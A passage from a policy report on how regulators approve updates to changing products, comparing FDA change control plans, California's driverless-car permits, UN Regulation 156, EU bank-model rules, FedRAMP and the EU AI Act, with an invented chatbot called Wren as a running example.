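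A company cannot release an update under the plan if the update misses its pass marks. It can legally keep the old version in place, or file a new submission for the update or for a revised plan. If it releases the update anyway, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

Enforcement depends heavily on the company's records, because the company runs the tests and decides whether each update passes. The company must open those records to FDA inspectors. The agency must refuse premarket approval to a company whose manufacturing and quality controls do not meet its rules, and it can sometimes refuse a 510(k) on similar grounds. An AI regulator that copied the plans without the power to inspect would have to trust the developer's own account of each update.

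### Few companies have plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices found in FDA databases and authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023. The figures appear in Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

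The public could find a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Companies can keep trade secrets out of the public summaries, so a part that seems to be missing may still be in the FDA's files. Among the plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 18% mentioned release notes. A doctor who does not reread the instructions could easily miss an update.

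Carvalho had earlier counted 15 devices with plans among the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, or 1.5%. That share is lower partly because the total includes devices authorised before plans existed. If the two counts used the same definitions, 28 of the 43 plans date from 2025, the first year after the final guidance, so use was growing quickly from a very low base. Carvalho also found 53 devices of all kinds with plans, so most of the early devices with plans did not involve AI.

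Dabek and colleagues called the low use a "missed opportunity" and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle, since manufacturers with different levels of experience had plans authorised. Timing is probably one reason for the low use, since an FDA official, MiRa Jacobs, described the plans as still in their early development stages, according to Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI*.

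The effort of planning may be another. A company must know at the time of filing which updates it will want, and the FDA must be satisfied with every listed change before it authorises the plan. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. A company that wants to start selling quickly has little reason to include an optional plan that gives reviewers more to question. It can file a new 510(k) later if an update proves worth the effort.

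These counts show how many companies have permission to update in this way, not how many have done so. Fibresolve is a documented case, with one update about two years after authorisation. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether plans keep devices safe through a long series of changes.

### How far the method could reach general-purpose models

A plan could have covered some of Wren's eight changes in September. Wren's maker could have listed compression of the weights, a shorter reasoning time and small edits to the system prompt, each with a set of test questions and a maximum permitted drop in score. The test for prompt edits would have needed questions about mixing medicines, since the short answers left out the warnings. The plan could also have included a looser biology filter if it set two pass marks, one for blocking dangerous requests and one for allowing harmless ones.

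Access to users' email would need a review because it gives Wren a use that the regulator never assessed. The new model of 30 September would also need one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not general permission for new uses or for replacing one model with another. The warmer tone is the hardest change to classify because, although the company could easily describe it in advance, retraining might also alter Wren's answers on debt, medicines or self-harm.

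Fibresolve gives one kind of answer about one disease, so sensitivity and specificity capture most of what can go wrong with it. Nobody has two numbers that cover a chatbot's failures as completely. Statistical tests can show whether an update has changed a chatbot's behaviour, but only in ways that someone has thought to measure. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore leave more risk untested than a plan for a scan reader, even if the company followed it fully.

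Unexpected abilities cause a further problem. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the company retrained the alarm to make it more sensitive and found that it could now predict a crisis. The company had to file because it wanted to advertise the new ability. This works reasonably well for a narrow device, because a hospital can do little with an ability that the device's display does not show. But people can use whatever a chatbot can do, whether or not its maker advertises it. If a retrained Wren became much better at helping with dangerous biology, its maker would not want to advertise the ability and, if only advertised abilities triggered a filing, would have no reason to report it. A plan for such a model would need tests for abilities that the company does not want, and a result above a set level would send the update back for review.

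The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that companies limit how far the software can change. An AI regulator could similarly approve limits on behaviour for routine changes and review new models and new tools individually. Wren would then have needed about three reviews in September instead of eight, counting the warmer tone. The company could have made the other five changes on the day it wanted to.

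Monitoring after release would have to make up for some of what the tests miss. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating this monitoring on AI devices that have unpredictable outputs and could seriously harm patients, and leaving other devices to ordinary safety rules. A general-purpose model used for medical advice would meet both conditions.

### Generative devices and licences for clinical AI

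The FDA regulates software as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A triage product sold to hospitals therefore falls under the agency's authority, but a general chatbot built on the same model may not, even if it answers questions about chest pain.

In November 2024, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices, including how to test them before release and monitor them afterwards. A year later the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The guidance on plans for future changes applies to any AI device, but all of its examples are devices that perform narrow tasks, and most of the plans the FDA had reviewed by then were for machine-learning devices. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a 2025 FDA draft on AI device software more generally also discussed monitoring for data drift,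 which occurs when patients or equipment come to differ from those in the training data.

Unlike Imvaria, the maker of a generative device may rent its model from another company. If that company retrains the model, the hospital's triage tool could change overnight, and the device maker cannot list in its plan changes that it doesn't make or know about beforehand. It could insist on a fixed version, but AI companies retire old versions, sometimes within months. The device maker would then need either a new submission or a plan broad enough to cover a replacement.

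Some health-policy scholars have proposed licensing clinical AI in roughly the way that states license doctors. A doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, and then practises within a defined scope, with a licence that must be renewed periodically and that a board can suspend. Doctors don't need new approval each time they learn something, which makes the comparison appealing for AI systems that keep changing. The proposal resembles provisional approval, with supervised practice as the early stage. A related federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

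The analogy with licensing doctors is weaker for updates. A doctor's skills and character rarely change overnight, but when Wren's maker replaced the model on 30 September, it was more like sending a different doctor to work under the same name. A licensing board would want to examine the new doctor, so it would still need a rule for deciding when an updated system counts as a new applicant. A bad update also reaches every patient at every hospital that uses the system, possibly on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. Waiting for complaints would therefore be too slow, and a licence for clinical AI would probably need to require advance tests of updates, much like those in a PCCP.

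## Driverless cars, bank models and cloud services: which changes need a new approval

Fibresolve, the lung-scan reader, changed once in about two years under its plan. Driverless cars change far more often, with developers updating the software "sometimes multiple times a day" during testing, according to a carmakers' letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). California still licenses these cars in stages, so its rules are the closest working example of staged approval for a constantly revised AI system. Banks, cloud companies and aircraft makers also keep changing products that a regulator has approved, and their regulators use different tests for when a change needs a new approval.

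### California's three permits

US federal law lets carmakers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets safety standards, so no federal agency approves a driving system before it reaches the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does require permits. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company must earn three of them, one after another (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The earlier rules let a company apply for the last permit without having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*.

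| Permit | What the company must show first | What it may then do | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests under controlled conditions that imitate the roads it will use; trained test drivers with good records; $5 million of insurance | Drive on public roads with its own test driver in the seat; carry passengers, but not for money | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver; a communication link to the car; a plan for police and fire crews | Drive with nobody in the driver's seat; still no fares | Two years, renewable |
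| Deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing; records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars | Carry paying passengers, or sell and lease cars | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

These mileages are for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step. The company must drive the required miles throughout the vehicle's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and hours for which it designed the system.

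Every application must also describe a safety case, which the California DMV defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The description covers the hardware, software, AI, cybersecurity and the company's safety management. The company does not have to submit all its evidence, but the DMV can ask for more and can consult outside experts.

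The two testing permits work much like investigational authorisation for a drug, and a deployment permit works like full approval. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had received one for driverless testing, and only Waymo, a sister company of Google, had a permit for driverless deployment.

### Seven changes that need an amended permit

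California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven changes that a company with a deployment permit may not make until the DMV approves an amended application. The company needs approval to raise the car's level of automation, use a new type of road, enter a new area, add a new make or model, or change the days or hours of operation. It also needs approval to remove a restriction in the permit, such as a rule against driving in fog, or to raise the top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one. The amended application requires an updated safety case, another 25,000 test miles and a fee of $3,275.

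The California Code of Regulations' *Amendment of Application* contained an earlier version of the list in 2024. Neither version includes changes to the driving software. A company can retrain the model that steers the car and send it to the whole fleet without seeking approval, as long as the cars keep to the same roads, hours and speeds.

California's rules push companies to update their driverless cars. An applicant must certify that it will provide updates at least once a year, or as often as safety requires, and in time for any change in traffic law. If a private customer owns the car, the company must not let it drive itself until the available updates are installed. A vaccine licence has the opposite effect, because it makes a dose that differs from the approved version unlawful.

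The DMV did consider a trigger based on the system itself, proposing that companies with testing permits resubmit the safety case within ten business days of any "material" modification to its main elements. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it dropped the idea after commenters objected that nobody could tell which changes were material and that reporting them all would be a burden. The carmakers had also called reporting every software version impractical. A company now gives the version number when it applies for a testing permit, and again if the DMV asks after an incident.

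SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, complained that companies would have to file an update and pay $70 to change a licence plate. The final rules kept that requirement for test cars, so a company must file an update to replace a stolen plate, though it doesn't always have to file one for a new neural network.

A list of this kind is easier to apply than a general test of whether a system has changed. Both the company and local residents know whether it plans to enter a new city, whereas engineers can argue for weeks about whether a retrained model is materially different. The list also lets companies release safety fixes the same day. The speed trigger covers gradual increases, because the DMV measures them from the permitted speed and not from the previous month's speed. Two increases of 10 miles per hour would together need approval, though neither would alone.

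The list does not cover gradual changes in how the car behaves. A company that expands must submit an updated safety case, which shows the DMV everything that has changed since the last one, but a company that stays within its permit could replace all of its software, one update at a time, without ever filing an amendment.

Approval to expand a robotaxi service can be slow. On 21 November 2025 the California DMV let Waymo extend its service to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, and approved a new vehicle, the Ojai (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Paid rides also need the consent of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), so in January 2026 Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The CPUC's approval took effect on 14 August, almost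 nine months after the DMV's (CPUC, 2026). In that time Waymo could have sent its existing cars any number of software updates without amending its deployment permit.

A rule modelled on California's would have required review of two of the eight September changes to Wren, the invented chatbot. Loosening the biology filter resembles removing a restricted condition, and giving Wren access to users' email resembles adding a new type of road. The warmer tone, the compressed weights and even the new model of 30 September would not have required review.

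### Cruise: two permits out of three

The DMV can also withdraw part of a permission, and it has done so in two well-known cases. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to run paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and Cruise agreed.

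On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the kerb, which its software was meant to do after many collisions. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

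Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver in the seat, so the suspension sent the company back to the first stage instead of shutting it out of the state. A single licence would not have allowed this. Even with that permit, Cruise never recovered. It recalled 950 cars to change how they pulled over, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

No trigger on California's list would have led the DMV to review the pull-over manoeuvre in advance, because the software performed it on streets and at hours that the permit already covered. An earlier review might also have missed the danger, since a tester would have had to think of a pedestrian trapped under the car.

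### Waymo: the freeways only

The 2026 rules gave the DMV explicit power to impose narrower limits, such as a smaller fleet, fewer roads, shorter hours or a human back in the driver's seat. The DMV can impose them immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

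Waymo began driving passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway service in May 2026 because its cars had entered construction zones, and in June it recalled its fleet to correct the software. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the company's federal recall report described more than a dozen such cases. Waymo returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

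On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and the video spread widely. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted by Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, the agency referred to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.

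The bar is much more targeted than the Cruise suspension. Waymo went on carrying passengers on city streets, where it has a strong record. It claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. An average like that can hide a serious weakness in one setting, and a regulator that could only approve or ban would have had to choose between ignoring the danger to construction workers and removing a service that probably prevents injuries. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority, evidently because of the risk to its reputation.

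The new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections, according to a DMV statement reported by CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The fix that preceded the July return was presumably judged adequate, but it failed within four months. To get a restriction lifted, a company must send the DMV data showing how it has dealt with the problem. California therefore reviews software updates only after the old software has failed in public. The current bar will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

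A similar power over chatbots would need a permit with parts that a regulator could remove. An official could withdraw Wren's access to email, or its use by people under 18, and leave the rest. A harmful behavior in ordinary conversation would be harder to restrict, because it isn't confined to one feature or group of users. The DMV also had help from witnesses. Police officers saw the Waymo on Interstate 280, bystanders filmed it, and since July 2026 officers have been able to issue formal notices of traffic violations, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. A chatbot regulator would lack this help, because when a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice in private, often nobody else sees it.

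California's 2026 rules may not last. The Teamsters union has promised to sue over them, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them, according to Inside Global Tech. The union and the politicians object mostly to driverless trucks.

### Numbering the software: UN Regulation 156 and China

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority approves each type of car before the maker can sell it. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes shared vehicle rules, brought software updates into that system with *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The United States does not take part. The regulation covers updates sent over the air and those a garage installs by cable.

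The authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for three years. The manufacturer must then track the software in each approved type of car with an identifier called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a technical regulation, so the software that matters for Regulation 79, on steering, has the identifier R79SWIN. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions each identifier covers, and must assess whether each update affects the approval or requires an extension, as itemis' *UNECE R156* describes.

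Suppose a carmaker sends out one update that changes the music player and another that makes the steering assistance correct more sharply. The music player does not affect any approval, so the maker records its assessment and sends the update. The steering update changes something the authority tested, so the maker has to seek an extension of the approval, and the software gets a new identifier, called an R79SWIN. An inspector can later read the identifier from the car and compare it with the file.

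This solves a problem that defeated the soldiers in *Doe v. Austin*, who could not show which doses were outside the licence. It also means the authority need not be told about every version, but the boundary is still in dispute. A working document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes deleting a duty to declare certain software version changes each time they occur, so European regulators and Californian carmakers now have the same complaint.

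An RXSWIN for a chatbot would need to correspond to a specific regulation. Steering and braking have their own technical standards and, in most cars, separate software. Wren uses the same weights to give advice on medicines and to tell jokes, so every retraining would change every identifier.

China reviews driving software more directly. Under a joint notice on connected cars that its industry ministry and market regulator issued in February 2025, a carmaker must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them. If an update changes technical parameters that the car's approval depends on, the carmaker must get the approval amended first. An update to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under some conditions, needs the ministry's permission. The notice also forbids companies to use an update to conceal a defect, since a quiet software fix can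 replace a public recall.

A Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The ministry met carmakers the next month and told them to update less often and to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance features on large groups of customers. Less frequent updates are easier to review and allow more time to find faults in each version, but they also delay fixes for known faults. California and China have taken opposite approaches to this trade-off, and there is no good comparison of the results.

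### Bank models: a threshold in numbers

Large banks in the EU can use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. The model estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and the bank uses these estimates to weight its loans by risk. The weighted total is called its risk-weighted exposures. If a new version of the model makes the loans look safer, the total falls and the bank can lend more with the same capital, so supervisors have reason to distrust claimed improvements.

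Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to credit-risk models into three classes. A bank needs prior permission if the change cuts risk-weighted exposures by 15% or more within the area the model covers, or by 1.5% or more across the bank's whole credit business. If the change is below both limits but still cuts exposures within the model's area by at least 5%, the bank must notify the supervisor two months before using the new version. It can report smaller changes afterwards, at least once a year. Some changes are classified by type regardless of size, so a new definition of default, for example, can need permission even if it barely changes the bank's risk-weighted exposures.

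Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted credit exposures, of which €8 billion come from mortgages covered by a single model. The bank retrains the model on newer data.

| New mortgage total | Fall within the model's area | Fall across the bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7.8 billion | 2.5% | 0.2% | Report it afterwards |
| €7.4 billion | 7.5% | 0.6% | Notify two months before |
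| €6.6 billion | 17.5% | 1.4% | Wait for permission |

Under the bank-wide limit, even a modest change to a very large model can require permission. If mortgages made up €40 billion of a €100 billion total, a 4% fall in the mortgage amount would reduce the total by €1.6 billion, or 1.6%, and the bank would need permission.

Two further rules are meant to keep banks from gaming the thresholds. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must put it in the more serious class, and it may not split one large change into several small ones. The ban on splitting is aimed at deliberate evasion, so two separate retrainings a year apart, each cutting the total by 12.5%, would need only advance notice, though together they would remove almost a quarter of the original total.

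The European Banking Authority, which drafts these rules, has since worked on a revision meant to simplify the classes and require permission for fewer changes. Part of the old regulation is already obsolete, because in 2025 EU law stopped banks from using their own models for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures.

Bank supervisors have two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They care mainly about one number, and they know which way the bank wants to move it. The thresholds count only falls in risk-weighted exposures, so a bank that becomes more cautious does not trigger them. An AI rule could similarly let a company tighten a filter freely but make it wait to loosen one, much as drug law treats warnings on a label. But a filter that blocks more can also block someone asking how to treat an overdose, and no single number would show whether the change had made Wren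 safer overall.

### FedRAMP: from permission to notice

FedRAMP is the US government programme that clears commercial cloud services, such as email and data storage, for use by federal agencies. Since 2011 it has aimed to check each service once so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. An independent assessor tests the service against hundreds of security controls.

For years the most prominent clearance for cloud services was a "provisional authority to operate", granted by a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The evidence was complete, but the authority was provisional because the board could not accept risk on behalf of other agencies, and each agency still had to decide whether to trust the service with its own data. A 2022 law replaced the board, and the label has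 gone out of use.

Cloud services change daily, and FedRAMP used to require approval for each "significant change". The provider wrote an analysis of the effect on security, often had the assessor review it, and waited for a government official to approve the change. A provider could wait months to install a change that made its service safer, and some kept a separate government version that lagged behind the commercial one.

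In 2025 FedRAMP published a new standard under which providers notify agencies of most significant changes instead of asking permission. Routine work, such as installing security patches, needs no special notice. For an "adaptive" change, which adjusts the service without altering its basic risks, the provider gives notice within ten business days of finishing. For a "transformative" change, the provider gives notice 30 business days before work starts, ten business days before, and again afterwards. One of FedRAMP's examples is a new AI feature that handles government data differently from the existing service. Where feasible, agencies should be able to opt out of transformative changes. Only a change in the service's overall security level still requires a new assessment.

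Under these rules, Wren's new model of 30 September would probably have counted as transformative. Its maker would have had to announce it in mid-August, about two weeks before the regulator approved the version the new model would replace. The 30 days would have been a short delay for a company that plans its releases months ahead, and the regulator would have known that the approval it was about to give would soon be out of date.

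Notice without a veto suits FedRAMP because its customers are agencies with security staff, contracts and regular monitoring reports. An agency that dislikes a change can complain with some effect or move its data elsewhere. A member of the public who receives the same notice about a chatbot can do little except stop using it. Notices about consumer AI would have to go to a regulator with the expertise to understand them and the power to stop the release.

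### Who decides how big a change is

When each new version of a product is compared with the previous one, a powerful new system can look like a minor addition, even if every step has its own justification. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it certified the MAX as an amendment to that approval. The amendment let Boeing meet older standards for parts it had not significantly changed, and helped airlines avoid expensive retraining of pilots. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, altered how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the safety assessment it sent to the FAA did not reflect the increase, and many of the officials responsible did not know about it. MCAS relied on a single sensor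 at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and later changes to them.

Boeing's understatement of MCAS raises the same difficulty as the smaller regimes, because the company making a change is usually the first to say how large it is.

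| Regime | Who classifies the change | If the regulator does not respond | If the company gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California driverless cars | The company, against a list of seven | The company may not make a listed change | Immediate suspension is possible for functions it did not disclose |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer, under an audited process | Updates that do not affect the approval go ahead; others wait | The authority can withdraw the approval |
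| EU bank models | The bank, choosing the higher class if in doubt | Large changes wait; medium ones go ahead after two months | The supervisor can reclassify the change and demand more capital |
| FedRAMP, since 2025 | The provider | The change goes ahead | The provider may have to seek approval in advance again |

The effect of a regulator not responding differs between the columns of this table that matter to a company. Where a change must wait for approval, a slow regulator delays good updates as well as bad ones, and companies will be tempted to describe a change as smaller than it is. Where a change can go ahead without a response, an understaffed regulator lets everything through without having decided to. The two-month period for medium changes to bank models is a compromise that gives the supervisor time to object but requires it to act within that time to stop a change.

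The penalties apply only if somebody finds the mistake. Bank supervisors work with the largest banks continuously and can compare a model's predictions with the defaults that follow. Cloud assessors return every year. The DMV relies more on misbehaviour that is visible on the road, and can then ask for the software version. The FDA has mainly the device maker's own records for changes under a PCCP. Outside monitoring of a chatbot cannot show whether the company classified a change correctly.

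FedRAMP's sanction may be the easiest to adapt. A provider on a formal corrective action plan can lose the right to make changes by giving notice and have to ask for permission again, as a vaccine maker that repeatedly breaks the rules can. This sanction would give an AI company a reason to classify its updates honestly, because misclassifying one would slow down all the later ones. The bank rule for doubtful cases would also help, at no cost to the regulator.

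Neither would settle the case of Wren's warmer tone. Its maker would have called the change small in good faith. California would not have required a filing, there would have been nothing to measure against a bank-style threshold, and FedRAMP would probably have accepted a notice ten business days later. By 3 October, when that notice was due, Wren would already have had a new model for three days.

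## The EU AI Act: early use, full assessment and substantial modification

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates AI systems directly, whatever product they are part of. It has counterparts to investigational, emergency and full approval, and a rule for when a changed system needs a new assessment. These provisions apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mostly by their use and not by a model's general abilities.

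High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples. The company that puts a system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as an employer, is its deployer.

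### Dates now in force

No provider has yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so the Act's split between early use and full assessment is untested. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

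| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

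The articles on assessment and emergency use have formally applied since August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone them, but they refer to requirements that do not yet bind anyone. Until December 2027, a company can sell recruitment software in the EU without any assessment under the Act.

### The full route: conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out, without involving a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to check products.

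Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception within Annex III because their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. AI in an Annex I product goes through the usual procedure for that product, which for medical devices often involves a notified body.

Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation requires a regulator that can refuse permission, and most Annex III uses have no such regulator. A company selling software that ranks job applicants judges its own evidence, signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling. National authorities can inspect the company's files later, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can extend outside assessment to those Annex III uses without a new law.

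### The emergency route

Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, authorise a high-risk system before its assessment is finished. The authority may do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period, and the remaining procedures must be completed "without undue delay", according to the copy of the text in RGPD's *Article 46*.

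Suppose a flood overwhelms an emergency call centre, and the region wants a new AI system to rank calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 46, the authority could allow this while the provider finishes its assessment, but only after concluding that the system meets the Act's requirements. An official would therefore examine the system before its emergency use, whereas the provider would ordinarily assess it alone. The FDA, by contrast, can accept weaker evidence than usual under an EUA.

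Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Discarding the results does not undo actions already taken because of them, such as an arrest based on a face match.

Article 46 sets no maximum period, and "undue delay" is open to argument, so an authorisation could linger as some US pesticide registrations did.

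### The investigational route

A company can test a high-risk system before its assessment in two ways. One is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, where the company develops and tests the system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The plan can include trials with real users. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it does not face fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage.

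The other way is to test the system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under Article 60. The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test can normally begin, as a US drug trial can, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it explains why. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard any recommendation or decision the system makes.

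Article 61 requires informed consent. Participants must be told the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their personal data. Law enforcement has a narrow exception when asking for consent would prevent the test.

A job applicant who had agreed to a trial could therefore ask the employer to disregard the score the software gave her CV. Once the provider has completed its assessment and put the software on sale, she no longer has that option. The employer must tell her it is using a high-risk system, and she can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her. The Act gives her no general right to have a person decide instead, though EU data protection law offers some protection against decisions made entirely by machine.

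General-purpose models and ordinary AI systems have no equivalent testing route. AI companies routinely show a new version to a random share of their users, or put it on a public comparison site before release. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether these experiments count as putting the product on the market. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls on the Commission to clarify this without making such tests too hard. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates, supported or commented on the series that includes the paper.

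### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

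A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is therefore not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that "continue to learn" after release, as long as the provider fixed the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For most Annex III uses, the provider both writes and approves the plan, whereas FDA officials review a PCCP. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how often they must repeat it. A provider that expects many updates has a reason to describe them loosely, and outsiders might not see the description until an inspection.

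The Act's texts also differ on how certain the effect on compliance must be. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while Recital 128 covers one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind. This matters because a provider often cannot know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the update. Under the recital's wording, that uncertainty alone could be enough to require a new assessment.

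Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer doing a new assessment can reuse tests on anything the modification did not affect. For example, a vendor that changed only how its software explains its rankings could reuse its accuracy tests.

The Commission has not yet explained how to apply the definition. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The Commission had yet to issue guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026, and does not appear to have done so since. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not qualify, with numerical thresholds where practical.

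### Three updates to a recruitment tool

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has assessed the software for that purpose.

The vendor might retrain the software every year on the latest twelve months of applications. The retraining needs no new assessment if the initial assessment covered a plan for the schedule, the kind of data and the acceptable results. If the plan allows a gap of up to two percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, a retrained version with a one-point gap is within the plan. A five-point gap is outside it, even if the vendor retrained on schedule, because the vendor never assessed a result like that. If there was no plan, the need for a new assessment depends on how the retraining affects compliance, and CERRE treats this as a grey area.

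The retailer might instead feed in staff attendance records so that the software can also rank employees for promotion. This changes the purpose, because promotion is a separate use in Annex III, and nobody has validated the software on this kind of data. CERRE considers such a change likely to be substantial. A new data source could require a new assessment even if the purpose stayed the same. For example, if the vendor added references from previous employers, the software might start to mark down people who had taken time off to care for children, a kind of bias that the Act's data requirements are meant to prevent.

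Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one that makes its rankings much more accurate. The definition has no exception for improvements. According to CERRE, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the replacement. If it did not, the recital's example of a new software architecture suggests that the result is a new system. The vendor could try to plan for replacements by listing tests that any new model must pass. It is unclear whether an authority would accept that as planning, since the vendor would be describing a model that its supplier had not yet built.

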